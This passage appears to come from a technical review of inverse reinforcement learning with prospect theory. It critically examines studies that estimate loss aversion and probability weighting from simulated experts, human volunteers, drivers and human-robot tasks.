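The observer could try many values of the parameters and keep the best. Ratliff and Mazumdar instead compute which way to move them. Let θ be one of the parameters of v, and let φ(s,a) be the rate at which Q(s,a) changes with θ. A change in θ alters the felt value of each surprise directly. It also alters the surprises themselves, since they are differences between action values. The two effects must cancel, because the average felt surprise has to stay at v₀:

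Σ p(s′|s,a) · [ ∂v/∂θ + v′(y)·( d·φ(s′,a*) − φ(s,a) ) ] = 0

Here v′ is the slope of v and a* is the best action in the next state. The equation has the same structure as a Bellman equation, with the direct effect ∂v/∂θ in place of the reward, and the same kind of iteration solves it. Ratliff and Mazumdar prove that the derivative exists for almost all parameter values. It may not exist where two actions tie for best, because a tiny change in θ can then switch a*.

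In the gamble above, the equation gives φ = −2/9 for k₋, so raising k₋ slightly from 2 lowers the gamble's value by about 2/9 of the increase.

The last step connects φ to the demonstrations. Under the softmax rule, the logarithm of the probability of a recorded action changes with θ at the rate

η · [ φ(s,a) − Σ P(b|s)·φ(s,b) ].

Each accepted gamble in the recordings therefore lowers the estimate of k₋ by about 0.70 per unit of step size, and each refusal raises it by about 0.19. These changes cancel when the expert accepts 21% of the time, the rate the model predicts for k₋ = 2. The full procedure starts with a guess at the parameters, solves for Q and then for φ, adds up these contributions over the data, takes a step that improves the likelihood, and repeats with the updated parameters. The likelihood can have several local peaks, so Ratliff and Mazumdar run the procedure from five random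 starting points and keep the best result.

### Only the ratio of the coefficients matters

The parameter list includes both k₊ and k₋, but with an acceptance level of zero no amount of data can determine both. Suppose that some Q solves the defining equation, and multiply v by any positive constant c. Then

Σ p(s′|s,a) · c·v(y) = c · Σ p(s′|s,a) · v(y) = c · 0 = 0,

so the same Q still solves it, and the expert behaves in exactly the same way. An expert with k₊ = 1 and k₋ = 2 is indistinguishable from one with 10 and 20. In the example, Q equals (k₊ − k₋)/(k₊ + k₋), which depends only on the ratio. The likelihood is flat along every line on which the two coefficients grow in proportion, and the point where the search stops on such a line depends on where it began. The argument also covers the offset and logarithmic functions, since the coefficients multiply those in the same way.

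An acceptance level other than zero would not solve the problem. If the observer fixes v₀ at 1, for example, both coefficients may become identifiable, but only because the observer has chosen a unit for felt value. Multiplying v₀ by c along with the coefficients restores the redundancy. The observer can infer only the ratio k₋/k₊, which is λ, from behaviour.

The ratio is not always easy to learn either, because different combinations of loss aversion and curvature can produce the same choices. If the exponents are equal, whether an expert accepts an even gamble depends on λ and α only through λ^(1/α). The 1992 values, λ = 2.25 and α = 0.88, therefore give the same choices on even gambles as λ = 1.59 and α = 0.5. Telling these two pairs apart requires gambles with other odds. When the better outcome has a probability of 0.93, an expert with the 1992 values gives it an implied weight of 0.88,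 while an expert with the second pair gives it 0.99.

The observer also needs the environment to be partly random, since without randomness there are no surprises to apply v to and the expert looks risk-neutral. Lazzati and Metelli prove the corresponding result for an expert who applies a utility function to the total return.

Fixing x₀ at zero is less restrictive than it seems, at least in a task that never ends. Moving the reference point by x₀ lowers every action value by the same amount, x₀/(1 − d), and adding a constant to all options doesn't change the softmax choice probabilities. But this also shows how limited the model is. Its expert compares each outcome with a current expectation, so the fits don't describe someone who measures gains and losses from, for example, the money they had at the start. The 2019 article leaves open how to estimate the reference point and the acceptance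 level, and Nar, Ratliff and Sastry study reference points in separate work.

### The grid-world tests

Ratliff and Mazumdar tested the method on simulated experts moving across a grid. An expert chooses one of eight directions and moves that way with probability 0.93, or in each of the other seven with probability 0.01. Ordinary cells give a reward of 0.1 and darker ones −0.1, while one kind of final cell gives 1 and another −1. The observer knew these probabilities and rewards, as well as d = 0.95 and η = 4. Almost everything the observer could learn about v therefore came from how the experts planned around the 7% chance of moving in an unintended direction.

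For each of five experts, Ratliff and Mazumdar simulated 1,000 trajectories and fitted a function of the same type as the expert's. They measured how far the fitted policy was from the true one by the total variation distance, which is the share of probability that would have to move from some actions to others for the two policies to agree in a given state. The last two columns show Ratliff and Mazumdar's averages over all states.

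| λ = k₋/k₊ | α (gains) | β (losses) | Original v | v with offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.019 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.020 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.016 | 0.012 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.047 | 0.010 |

These errors are small, and in every case the fitted policy had the same most likely path as the expert. Ratliff and Mazumdar conclude that the offset improves accuracy as well as speed. Some caution about accuracy seems warranted, because the errors in the second row differ by a third even though the two experts are identical (the offset cancels out when both exponents are 1). Only the last row shows a much larger gap.

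None of the five experts has the typical human profile, in which both exponents are below 1 and λ is above 1. The expert in the second grid experiment comes closer, with λ = 2, α = 0.7 and β = 0.9. This expert used the original v. Ratliff and Mazumdar drew 10,000 trajectories from it and fitted several functions to them. The original and offset versions had the same average error, 0.015, but the offset version was much faster and avoided numerical problems.

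Even this expert is less loss-averse than λ = 2 suggests. When the exponents differ, the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain depends on the size of the surprise. The ratio is 2 for a surprise of 1 but only about 1.26 for a surprise of 0.1, and below about 0.03 a gain counts for more than an equal loss.

The longer manuscript also fitted a deliberately wrong model, the entropic map, an exponential function with a single parameter. It makes the expert either risk-averse or risk-seeking throughout, so it can't curve one way for gains and the other way for losses. Its average error was 0.054, over three times that of the right model, although it still reproduced the expert's most likely path. The standard deviation of its errors across states was about 0.12, compared with 0.013 for the right model, so it must have been badly wrong in some states. The journal article omits this comparison.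 Its only "incorrect" model is the offset function, fitted to an expert with the original function, and the two functions have nearly the same shape.

### A close policy does not imply close parameters

All these scores compare policies, so a small error is good evidence about λ only if changing λ changes the policy a lot. How much it does depends on the stakes. In the even gamble for 1, raising λ from 2 to 3 changes the probability of accepting by 0.09, which the fits above would mostly have detected. If the expert can win or lose only 0.1, the same increase in λ changes the probability by 0.017, about the size of the errors in the table. An average over the whole grid mixes states that are informative about λ with states where λ hardly affects the policy.

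Mazumdar and colleagues report both true and fitted parameters for one expert. The true coefficients were 10 and 1, with exponents of 0.5, and the fitted logarithmic function had coefficients of 4.6 and 0.3. The coefficients have different meanings in the two functions, so comparing them does not test parameter recovery. The results do show that a low average policy error can be a poor sign of how well a fit captures the expert's risk attitude or most likely path. The logarithmic fit had a smaller average error than a fit with the correct function, but it made the expert look too risk-averse and got the most likely path wrong. The entropic fit got the path right, although its average error was more than four times that of the logarithmic fit.

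The errors are also little evidence of how well the models would predict behaviour in a new task, because Ratliff and Mazumdar fitted and scored each model in the same grid. Lazzati and Metelli study the known-reward problem for their own model. They prove that a utility function can explain an expert's behaviour perfectly in one environment and still mispredict the same expert when the transition probabilities or the rewards change. Demonstrations from several environments reduce this problem. The grid experiments don't rule out the same failure for v, which matters because people who estimate λ usually want to use it in other tasks.

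Mazumdar and colleagues do not compare their method with standard IRL because, they argue, learning how an expert makes decisions differs from learning a reward that reproduces the behaviour. The distinction is fair, but without the comparison we don't know how much of the behaviour a risk-neutral model with a flexible reward would have explained.

### More trajectories

Ratliff and Mazumdar also measured how the error falls with more data. For each sample size, up to 10,000 trajectories, they generated five datasets, fitted each from five random starts and averaged the policy errors. For n trajectories the errors followed

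error ≈ 0.04 · n^(−0.54),

close to the rate of n^(−0.5) that their theory predicts. The curve is easy to misread as a statement about loss aversion. The expert in this experiment used the entropic map, so the observer had one parameter to find and there was no λ.

The curve doesn't fit the prospect experts. At 1,000 trajectories it gives an error of about 0.001, whereas the errors in the table are at least ten times larger. It also implies that ten times as much data should cut the error by more than two thirds. The two grid experiments with the prospect functions show no such improvement. Their errors were mostly 0.010 to 0.020 with 1,000 trajectories and 0.015 with 10,000. The experts were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that something besides a shortage of data limited the fits. The search may have stopped at local peaks or run into the numerical problems that Ratliff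 and Mazumdar describe.

The theoretical guarantee is weaker than the curve. It bounds the policy error in each state by a training error plus a term that shrinks as the number of visits n to that state grows. For eight actions and 95% confidence, the second term is still about 0.86 after 1,000 visits, out of a maximum possible distance of 1. This term measures how far the observed action frequencies may be from the true probabilities, and it would be the same without a model of the expert. The guarantee does not bound the error in λ.

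### Real prices and simulated passengers

In the second example in both 2017 versions, a passenger sees the current price of a ride and decides whether to take it or wait. The state consists of the time and a price multiplier of 1.0, 1.4, 1.8 or 2.2. Waiting carries a small fixed penalty. The reward for riding is a satisfaction that declines with time, minus a fare that depends on the multiplier, the distance and an uncertain travel time. A passenger who is still waiting at the end has to take the ride.

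The price changes came from Uber data for Washington, D.C., recorded every three minutes in November 2016, and the travel times also came from Uber. Ratliff and Mazumdar estimated from these data that the normal price had an 88% chance of still applying at the next step, and the highest price a 55% chance. They simulated the passengers and their choices. They also made up the satisfaction level and its rate of decline, so they knew the reward only because they had chosen it.

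The average policy errors for the prospect functions were between 0.006 and 0.013. But every expert behind these numbers had k₊ and k₋ both equal to 1, so none had a loss coefficient larger than the gain coefficient. Ratliff and Mazumdar varied loss aversion in a set of plots, where the true and fitted policies look alike, but they give no errors for those cases. The text and a figure caption also contradict each other on whether more risk-averse passengers are more likely to ride. The journal article drops the example.

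### Thirty investors

The evidence from people comes from an earlier study by Shen and colleagues, who fitted a version of the same model to 30 volunteers in a brain scanner. At each step, the volunteer invested between 0 and 3 euros in an imaginary stock, saw the result and moved to a new market state that depended on how much they had invested. Each volunteer played 80 rounds of three decisions, or 240 decisions in total. The rewards were amounts of money, so the observer knew them. The best route called for large investments throughout, but only 17 of the 30 volunteers mainly followed it, and six mostly took the most cautious route, which lost money on average.

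Shen and colleagues fitted six parameters to each person: k₊, k₋, the two exponents, the discount factor and the choice precision. The overall size of k₊ and k₋ matters here because the model describes the volunteers while they are still learning. Doubling both coefficients doubles how fast expectations respond to surprises. Their size therefore gives information about the learning rate, but λ is still the ratio of the two coefficients.

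Shen and colleagues compared models using the Bayesian information criterion, which favors a good fit and penalizes each extra parameter. Applying v to the surprises improved the score over ordinary Q-learning by about 500 points, while applying v to the rewards improved it by only 23. Most people's fitted exponents were below 1 for both gains and losses, as prospect theory predicts.

This is considerable support for the idea that people react to surprises through a curved v, but much weaker evidence that 240 decisions are enough to measure any one person's loss aversion. Shen and colleagues show how the exponents vary across the volunteers but do not report the ratio k₋/k₊ or a parameter recovery test with 80 simulated rounds per person.

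## What have studies of drivers and robot partners found?

The simplest way to test prospect theory on people is to offer them a single choice with stated payoffs and odds. Only the risk parameters are then unknown, because the observer has no reward to learn or plan to reconstruct. Kwon and colleagues ran two studies of this kind, one about driving and one with a robot arm. They also reported a longer task in an appendix. They compared the CPT model with the softmax rule over expected rewards, which they call the "Noisy Rational" model.

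### Stopping at a yellow light

In the driving study, 30 people recruited online imagined returning a rental car as a traffic light turned yellow. If they accelerated and the light turned red, they would get a 500-dollar ticket. If they stopped, they would pay a late-return fee. In the high-risk version, the light turned red 95% of the time, so stopping had the higher expected reward. In the low-risk version, it turned red 5% of the time, so accelerating had the higher expected reward. Some questions gave the odds as a percentage, some as a count (the light had turned red for 19 of the last 380 cars that accelerated) and some not at all. Participants answered first with an eight-second limit and then with no limit.

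More people stopped than accelerated in every version. In the eight versions that gave odds, Kwon and colleagues report that 55% to 80% of people stopped. In separate questions where one option was much better, participants chose it 93% of the time, so they were not answering at random.

The score for each model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the observed and predicted shares:

KL = Σ P_observed(a) · log[ P_observed(a) / P_predicted(a) ]

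This measure is zero for a perfect prediction. Kwon and colleagues report its logarithm, so lower scores are better. The CPT model averaged −5.7 and the noisy rational model −3.3. The whole gain came from the low-risk versions. In the high-risk versions, the two models did about equally well (p = 0.67).

Prospect theory can explain this if the driver counts both the ticket and the late fee as losses from zero. With the 1992 medians, a 5% chance of a loss gets a weight of about 0.11, and the risk of the ticket feels as bad as a certain loss of about 41 dollars. A risk-neutral driver would pay at most 25 dollars to avoid that risk. For any late fee between those two amounts, the CPT driver stops and the risk-neutral driver accelerates. Kwon and colleagues do not give the fee, but it must have been above 25 dollars for accelerating to be the better choice.

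Loss aversion does not affect which option this driver prefers, because λ multiplies both losses. A larger λ only increases the difference in value between the options, which has the same effect on the choice probabilities as a larger choice precision η. An observer therefore could not separate λ from η, even with unlimited answers to these questions.

### Six parameters for one percentage

The fitted curves for the high-risk and low-risk versions differ, which suggests that Kwon and colleagues fitted each version separately. If so, they used six parameters (α, β, λ, γ, δ and η) to match very few percentages, perhaps only one per fit. The noisy rational model has only η, but that is enough to match any split in which most people choose the option with the higher expected reward. Most people did so in the high-risk versions but not in the low-risk ones, where the model could get no closer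 than an even split.

The result of the comparison therefore depends almost entirely on which option the majority chose. In a follow-up simulation, Kwon and colleagues kept the high-risk light and invented drivers who accelerated increasingly often. The CPT model matched these reckless drivers too. They reasonably take this as evidence that the model can handle aggressive drivers as well as cautious ones, but it also means that hardly any answer to this question could have counted against the model.

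The significance tests also call for caution. The main one has 239 degrees of freedom, which implies 240 paired scores, although the study had 30 participants. That number matches eight percentages multiplied by the 30 sets of parameter values that Kwon and colleagues sampled for each model. If the scores were produced this way, the test measures how consistently the sampled parameters fit the same eight percentages, and drawing more samples would lower the p-value without adding participants.

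The percentages are uncertain. In a sample of 30, 57% means that 17 people stopped and 13 accelerated. If the wider population were evenly divided, a sample of that size would be at least this uneven 58% of the time.

### Two towers of cups

In the second study, a person and a robot arm stacked five cups into one of two towers. The stable tower took more effort, but it never fell and earned 20 points. The unstable tower earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time. A collapsed tower earned nothing, according to a summary by the Stanford AI Lab, so the unstable tower was worth 21 points on average, one more than the stable tower.

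Fifty people first answered online. They read the points but had to learn the odds from five videos of each tower. The unstable tower stayed up in one of its five. The stable tower was chosen by 84% of people. The CPT model scored −8.7 and the noisy rational model −1.3. An even split scores about −1.4 against a share of 84%, so the noisy rational model was again at its limit. The CPT score corresponds to a prediction within about 0.7 percentage points of the observed share, but with 50 people that share has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the fit is much closer than the data can justify.

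Ten people then worked with the real robot. Each had ten practice trials, then one recorded trial with each version of the robot. The noisy rational robot predicted that people would build the unstable tower, and it often reached for the cup that the person wanted. The CPT robot predicted the stable tower, which people built in 75% of trials. With the CPT robot, the teams finished sooner and the arm travelled a shorter distance. Kwon and colleagues treat a shorter distance as a sign of safety, because the robot has to take detours when it gets in the person's way. Both differences were significant at the 5% level, this time with people as the unit of analysis. Participants also felt that they worked more efficiently with the CPT robot. Their preference for it fell just short of significance, and its lead on the other questions fell further short.

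This is good evidence that a robot helps more when it expects the right tower. It is weaker evidence for prospect theory, since a robot that copied the majority answer from the online survey would have expected the same tower. *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind* extends the idea to an agent that adapts to a partner whose attitude to risk it does not know. The agent coordinated better than one that assumed a rational partner, but the paper tested it only with simulated partners.

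As with the 100 and 130 dollars, a risk-neutral model with a different reward can also explain the choice. Suppose that seeing their tower stand is worth b points to people. The stable tower is then worth 20 + b and the unstable one 0.2 · (105 + b), so a risk-neutral person prefers the stable tower if b exceeds 1.25. The observer knows how many points each tower earns, but not whether the participants cared only about points. Calling the reward "known" assumes, without saying so, that they did. The expected scores are only one point apart, so a small error in the reward can reverse the prediction.

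### The 1992 medians choose the wrong tower

A robot designer with no data might use the 1992 medians. With α = 0.88, the 20 points have a felt value of about 14.0 and the 105 points about 60.1. With γ = 0.61, a probability of 0.2 gets a weight of about 0.26. The unstable tower is then worth about 15.7, more than the 14.0 for the 20 points, so the median CPT expert builds it. A robot using this model would make the same mistake as the noisy rational robot. Kwon and colleagues avoided this by fitting the parameters to people's choices.

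Raising γ above about 0.85, which makes probability weighting milder, would correct the prediction. So would lowering α below about 0.81, which makes felt value more curved. We can't tell from the online result which change is right. The two settings below both predict that exactly 84% of people choose the stable tower, but their predictions differ greatly for a new choice between 20 points for sure and a 5% chance of 400.

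| α | γ | η | Choose the stable tower | Choose 20 points over a 5% chance of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 84% | 97% |
| 0.70 | 0.61 | 1.22 | 84% | 33% |

A robot with the wrong setting would predict its partner well at this task but might fail at the next. Kwon and colleagues point out that both models learned from the same amount of data. That makes the comparison fair in one sense, but the data may still be too little to estimate six parameters.

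### Described and experienced odds

The description–experience gap may explain why the medians failed. People who read the odds, as Tversky and Kahneman's students did, tend to give rare events too much weight, but people who learn the odds by watching outcomes tend to choose as if they gave rare events too little. Success with the unstable tower was the rarer outcome, and the participants learned about it from videos or practice. If they underweighted it, they would prefer the stable tower.

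One cause of the gap is that a short run of trials often contains no rare events. This may have affected the laboratory result. Someone who tried the unstable tower five times during practice had a 33% chance of never seeing it stand, and a person who never saw it stand would have had little reason to believe in a 20% success rate. Missing rare events cannot explain the online result, because every online participant saw exactly one success in five trials. They must have given that success too little weight for some other reason, or chosen the stable tower for a reason unrelated to probability.

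In the maze study in the appendix, by contrast, the 17 participants were told the odds. Each played two games. A game had two mazes with the same walls but different rewards, and the player was in the first maze with probability 0.95 and in the second with probability 0.05, without knowing which. Players could see the rewards in both mazes and had two minutes to choose a path. At a few choices, the unlikely maze held a large prize or penalty. The next table compares two of these choices with the towers, using the 1992 medians throughout.

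| Choice | How people learned the odds | CPT value of the risky option | CPT value of the safe option | Majority choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 points with probability 0.2, or 20 for sure | videos | 15.7 | 14.0 | safe (84%) |
| 25 with probability 0.05, or 2 for sure | description | 2.2 | 1.8 | risky (12 of 17) |
| 1.6 with a 5% risk of losing 10, or at least 0.9 for sure | description | −0.4 | 0.9 | safe (15 of 17) |

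In both maze choices, most people gave up expected reward, and the median parameters correctly predict the direction. They can also explain the yellow-light choice if the late fee was in the right range. People were given the yellow-light odds as a description too, since even the count of 19 cars in 380 is a summary that someone else prepared. The median parameters therefore fail only where people learned from experience, as the description-experience gap would predict.

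This is suggestive, but the tasks also differ in their stakes and participants, and 20% is not a very small probability. A cleaner test would give half the participants the tower odds in words and show the rest videos. The question matters for inverse reinforcement learning because experts who drive, cook or operate machines have mostly learned their odds from practice. Yet in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) still use the 1992 medians for some of the simulated people who teach a navigating robot.

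Kwon and colleagues tested the models on new choices only in the maze study. They fitted each person's parameters on one game and used them to predict that person's path in the other. The CPT model predicted the paths better than the noisy rational model (p < 0.05, in a test that again counts people). This is stronger evidence than the closer fits in the other two studies, because extra parameters do not automatically improve predictions on new data. But it does not show that the parameters are right, since each person's six values came from a single path through one game.

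The maze model handles multi-step decisions differently from any of the approaches described earlier. Kwon and colleagues first computed the value of each position with an ordinary Bellman equation, using true probabilities, and then applied CPT to the values of the next positions. Their expert therefore distorts the immediate risk but treats all later risks neutrally. It distorts each later risk when it reaches it, so it can be time-inconsistent.

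### Shoppers and a robot that pushes sideways

Later studies of people around robots have measured more choices per person, with mixed results. In *Robot Navigation in Risky, Crowded Environments*, Suresh, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked 82 people to make nine choices each between routes through an imaginary supermarket during the COVID-19 pandemic. The shortest route took 5 minutes but passed the most sick people, the longest took 20 minutes and was the safest, and a third was in between. Suresh and colleagues conclude that CPT described the choices better than expected risk or conditional value at risk, a measure based on the worst outcomes.

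The study calculated errors in a way that guaranteed CPT's error could not be larger than the other models'. It measured how far each person's choices were from three fixed patterns, based on expected risk, risk aversion and insensitivity to risk. The error for expected risk was the distance to the first pattern. The error for conditional value at risk was the smaller of the distances to the first two, and the error for CPT was the smallest of all three. The average errors were 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, respectively. Even people who chose at random would have produced the same ranking, or at worst ties. The definition reflects a mathematical result that CPT can represent all three patterns, but the study did not estimate any CPT parameters, so it cannot show that people have the parameters required.

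Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, estimated parameters for each person. Ten people held the handle of a robot that would either help them reach a target or push them sideways. Before each attempt, they could relax or brace. Bracing took effort but protected them if the robot pushed. A screen showed the probability of a push, which was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. Participants continued at each level until they had succeeded ten times, and they went through all five levels twice.

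Five people braced almost regardless of how likely a push was, while the other five braced more often as it became more likely. Lin and colleagues fitted four parameters to each person: the cost of effort, the choice precision, and two that shape the probability weighting function. They fixed the value of success at 1 and of failure at −1, so they did not estimate loss aversion separately.

The estimates of the two weighting parameters varied a great deal when Lin and colleagues changed the starting values of the search. One of them ended at its lowest permitted value for six of the ten people, and the cost of effort did so for all five who nearly always braced. This makes sense, because someone who always does the same thing reveals very little about how their choices depend on probability. A two-parameter logistic curve fitted about as well as the CPT model. Lin and colleagues say they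 cannot claim that CPT applies directly to the task.

They do see one sign of distorted probabilities, but the pattern can arise without distortion. People who adjusted to the odds typically braced in fewer than 10% of attempts when the chance of a push was 10%, and more than half of them braced more often than the odds when a push was likely. This resembles underweighting of a rare event by people who could read its probability, but how often someone braces is not an estimate of how likely they think a push is. In Lin and colleagues' model, bracing is worthwhile when twice the weighted probability exceeds the effort penalty. If the penalty is 1, the choice precision is 5 and the person sees probabilities correctly, the model predicts bracing 2% of the time at a 10% risk and 98% of the time at a 90% risk.

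### Merging into a roundabout

These experiments gave people the payoffs. In *Interpretable Modelling of Driving Behaviors in Interactive Driving Scenarios*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2019) instead learned both a reward and two prospect-theory parameters from recordings of real traffic. They used 67 encounters at one roundabout entrance, each between a car about to enter and a car already inside. The entering driver could wait, with a predictable outcome, or go first. Going first was a gamble, because the other car might give way or keep its speed and force the entering car to brake.

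Sun and colleagues estimated the unknowns in stages. They first used maximum entropy IRL to learn the reward weights ω from trajectories that involved no such decision. The four features measured how close the car's speed was to that of traffic, how gently it accelerated, how smoothly its acceleration changed and how its position related to the other car's. They assumed that a driver's weights stay the same when a decision arises.

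With these weights they calculated the reward of the best trajectory for each outcome: waiting, going first while the other car yields, and going first but having to brake. They also needed the probability that the other car would yield. No recording contains this number, so they used a formula based on each car's time to collision (TTC), which is its distance from the crossing point divided by its speed:

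p = 1 / (1 + exp(TTC of entering car − TTC of other car))

If the entering car would arrive two seconds earlier, for example, the formula gives a probability of 0.88. Finally, Sun and colleagues put the CPT values of waiting and going first into the softmax rule and used a form of logistic regression to find the α and γ that best explained the drivers' decisions.

The order of these steps is a sensible way to deal with too many unknowns. The reward weights come from driving in which the gamble matters little, so the weights and the risk parameters aren't both estimated from the same decisions. However, any error in the weights passes into α and γ, and the last step can't correct it.

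The estimated α was 0.98, so felt value was almost proportional to reward. The estimated probability weighting parameter, γ, was 0.67, close to the 1992 median of 0.61. The model predicted 95.45% of decisions correctly, compared with 81.82% for a rule that used only the two times to collision.

Sun and colleagues do not say how many encounters they used to test the CPT model, but the percentages match 21 and 18 correct predictions out of 22, or about a third of the encounters. If the test used 22 encounters, the CPT model predicted three more correctly than the simple rule did. Even if the CPT model was right every time the simple rule was, the p-value for that difference would be 0.25. The percentages also match 63 and 54 out of 66, but then the test would have covered nearly all the data, including the encounters used for fitting.

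Sun and colleagues cut the 67 encounters into 2,680 one-second frames and tested a neural network on them in two ways. The network scored 65% when they kept each encounter entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. It scored 97% when they shuffled the frames, which put nearly identical moments from the same encounter into both sets. Their table of results uses the 97%, but the 65% is the better guide to new encounters. The CPT model looks much stronger against the 65%, though the simple rule also beats that figure and has no fitted parameters.

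The comparison also lacks a risk-neutral model with the same learned rewards, in which α and γ would both equal 1. The improvement over the simple rule could therefore come from the rewards, which contain information about speed and comfort that the rule doesn't use. Since the fitted α is almost 1, the case for prospect theory here depends on γ.

### What the roundabout parameters measure

The probability that γ distorts comes from the TTC formula, so the estimate of γ may reflect the formula's mistakes as much as the drivers' psychology. Suppose that other cars yield 74% of the time when the formula gives 88%, and that drivers know this from experience. The drivers are then judging the probability correctly, but an observer who trusts the formula will find that they treat 88% as 74%, which is almost exactly what γ = 0.67 implies. For the same reason, the estimate is weak evidence about the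 description–experience gap, even though these drivers must have learned about yielding from experience and the fitted γ implies that they overweight small probabilities.

The printed equation also attaches the weighted probability of yielding to the outcome in which the other car does not yield. When the other car has a 90% chance of yielding, a γ of 0.67 should give yielding a weight of about 0.76, but the printed equation gives it 0.24. This may well be a misprint, but if Sun and colleagues used the same equation in their calculations, the fitted γ does not have its usual meaning.

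α also does more than one job. Their softmax rule has no separate choice precision, which amounts to fixing η at 1. Lowering α from 1 to 0.88 shrinks the difference in felt value between rewards of 10 and 8 from 2 to about 1.35, so the driver appears less decisive as well as less sensitive to large rewards. An α near 1 may therefore mean that felt value is nearly straight, or that the original scale of the rewards happened to suit the drivers' consistency.

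The study provides no information about loss aversion. Sun and colleagues set the reference point to zero and treated every outcome as a gain, so λ, β and δ drop out of the equations. The worst outcome in the model is having to brake. The model excludes collisions, the rare disasters that make prospect theory seem relevant to driving.

### Other models of drivers and risk

Hamdar and Mahmassani (2014) had already applied prospect theory to traffic in *From Behavioral Psychology to Acceleration Modeling*, which built a subjective value function into a model of how drivers follow the car ahead. They calibrated the model on NGSIM, a collection of vehicle trajectories recorded on American roads, and it reproduced the breakdown of traffic flow into congestion. Car-following data record each driver's acceleration continuously, whereas an encounter at a roundabout gives one decision. But successive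 measurements are so similar that a thousand of them contain far less information than a thousand separate choices.

Some studies set the prospect theory parameters in advance instead of fitting them to data. *Adversarial Driving Behavior Generation Incorporating Human Risk Cognition for Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation* (2023), which creates difficult simulated traffic for testing self-driving cars, sets α and β to 0.88 and λ to 1 so that the simulated driver is not too cautious. That may be reasonable for a simulator, but setting λ to 1 assumes that the driver has no loss aversion.

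Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, consider the parameters of prospect theory hard to calibrate from driving data. They add that models based on the theory cover single decisions and leave out how a decision develops over time. The rival theories they review are similarly hard to calibrate.

One rival theory is risk allostasis, in which drivers adjust their speed and distance to keep the risk they feel near a preferred level. Drivers only have to notice when a situation feels too dangerous or too easy, rather than compare gambles. The preferred level can't be observed directly, and Rahmani and colleagues describe it as hard to estimate. *Modelling Intra-driver Behavioral Adaptation through Risk Sensitivity and Regime Transitions* (2025) develops a related car-following model based on the difficulty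 of the driving task. The paper combines simulator data with NGSIM recordings of real traffic, because the recordings don't directly measure distraction or sensitivity to risk.

Another approach models each obstacle as surrounded by a field of risk, strongest near the obstacle, and assumes that the driver steers and brakes to limit exposure. *Mathematical Models of Human Drivers Using Artificial Risk Fields* (2022) fitted such a model to individual drivers in a simulator. The difference between predicted and actual positions stayed fairly stable for predictions up to 20 seconds ahead, and the fitted parameters distinguished one driver from another. However, most of the fitted values for one parameter were close to zero, which indicated no effect. Extra parameters can be as hard to justify in these models as in prospect theory.

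Drift-diffusion models describe the decision process, in which noisy evidence for and against an action builds up until it reaches one of two boundaries and the driver acts. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Driver Cognition and Decision-Making Behaviors in High-Risk Scenarios*, applied this idea to 58 drivers who faced sudden dangers in a simulator. When another car cut in, 54 braked and 4 steered away. When a car ahead braked hard, 9 braked and 49 steered, and 18 of the 58 crashed. Average braking reaction times in the three test situations ranged from about 0.7 to 1.6 seconds, which leaves little time to compare gambles.

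Huang and colleagues found that their model captured these reactions better than three standard rules for car-following and lane-changing, though the comparison did not include prospect theory. Drift-diffusion models have an advantage when an observer has little data, because they predict when the driver will act as well as what the driver will do. Each emergency therefore provides two measurements, while a CPT model with a softmax rule uses only the choice.

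## Can the reward and the risk parameters be learned together?

Sun and colleagues estimated the roundabout drivers' rewards before their attitude to risk, so any error in the rewards carried over into the risk parameters. A joint method fits all the unknowns together in one likelihood. Joint learning can fail even with unlimited data, because some different combinations of reward and risk attitude produce the same behaviour. At least two groups have tried it with CPT, both only on simulated people. Others have tried it with simpler models of risk.

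### Two people leaving a room

Tian and colleagues simulated two people who have to leave a room through different doors without running into obstacles or each other. Both act at the same time, and each either moves one cell in any of four directions or stays put. Moves always succeed, so each person is uncertain only about what the other will do. CPT describes how they weigh that uncertainty.

To predict its partner's move, an agent must consider what the partner expects it to do, and so on without end. Tian and colleagues limit this regress with the quantal level-k model, in which k is the depth of reasoning. A level-0 agent doesn't plan. It reacts to its partner's intended move by the softmax rule, favouring whatever brings the highest immediate reward. A level-1 agent treats its partner as level 0, and a level-2 agent treats its partner as level 1. Tian and colleagues stop at level 2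 because psychologists have found that most people reason no deeper than that.

At each depth, the agent predicts a probability for every action b of its partner, turns these probabilities into decision weights ρ(b), and values its own options with a nested recursion:

V(s) = max over a of Σ ρ(b) · v( r(s,a,b) + d·V(s′) )

The sum for each action a is the action value Q(s,a), which goes into the softmax rule with the choice precision η fixed at 1. The observer solves the level-1 problem first because the level-2 agent's predictions depend on the level-1 solution.

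Reasoning depth and probability weighting both affect how boldly an agent behaves. If a level-1 agent expects its partner to give way with probability 0.8, then with γ = 0.5, the value in the simulations, it gives that chance a weight of about 0.50 and becomes more cautious. A level-2 agent expects a pushier partner. If it puts the chance of giving way at 0.1, it gives that chance a weight of about 0.20 and becomes bolder. In 100 simulated games for each pairing, CPT raised the success rate of two level-1 agents and lowered it for the other pairings. An observer who sees someone hold back can't tell from that one move whether the person reasons deeply or distorts probabilities.

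### Why every reward has to be at least 1

A nested recursion may never converge unless each update shrinks the error in V. Tian and colleagues prove that theirs converges if every one-step reward is at least 1. Discounting multiplies an error in the future value by d, and applying v then multiplies it by roughly the slope of v, α·x^(α−1), where x is the reward plus the discounted future value. When x is at least 1, the slope is at most α, so with α = 0.7 and d = 0.9, each update leaves at most 63% of the error. If x were 0.01, the slope would be about 2.8 and the error would grow.

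In risk-neutral IRL, an observer could meet this condition by adding the same constant to every reward, which doesn't change the best policy in an endless task. With CPT, the constant moves every outcome further from the reference point. Suppose the expert faces an even chance of 0 or 1, with α = 0.7 and no probability weighting. The expert values this gamble the same as a sure 0.37, which is 0.13 below its average. After 1 is added to both outcomes, the expert values it the same as a sure 1.47, only 0.03 below its average. The condition therefore makes the expert less averse to risk. It also turns every outcome into a gain, including a collision in the simulated room, which earns the smallest available reward of 1.

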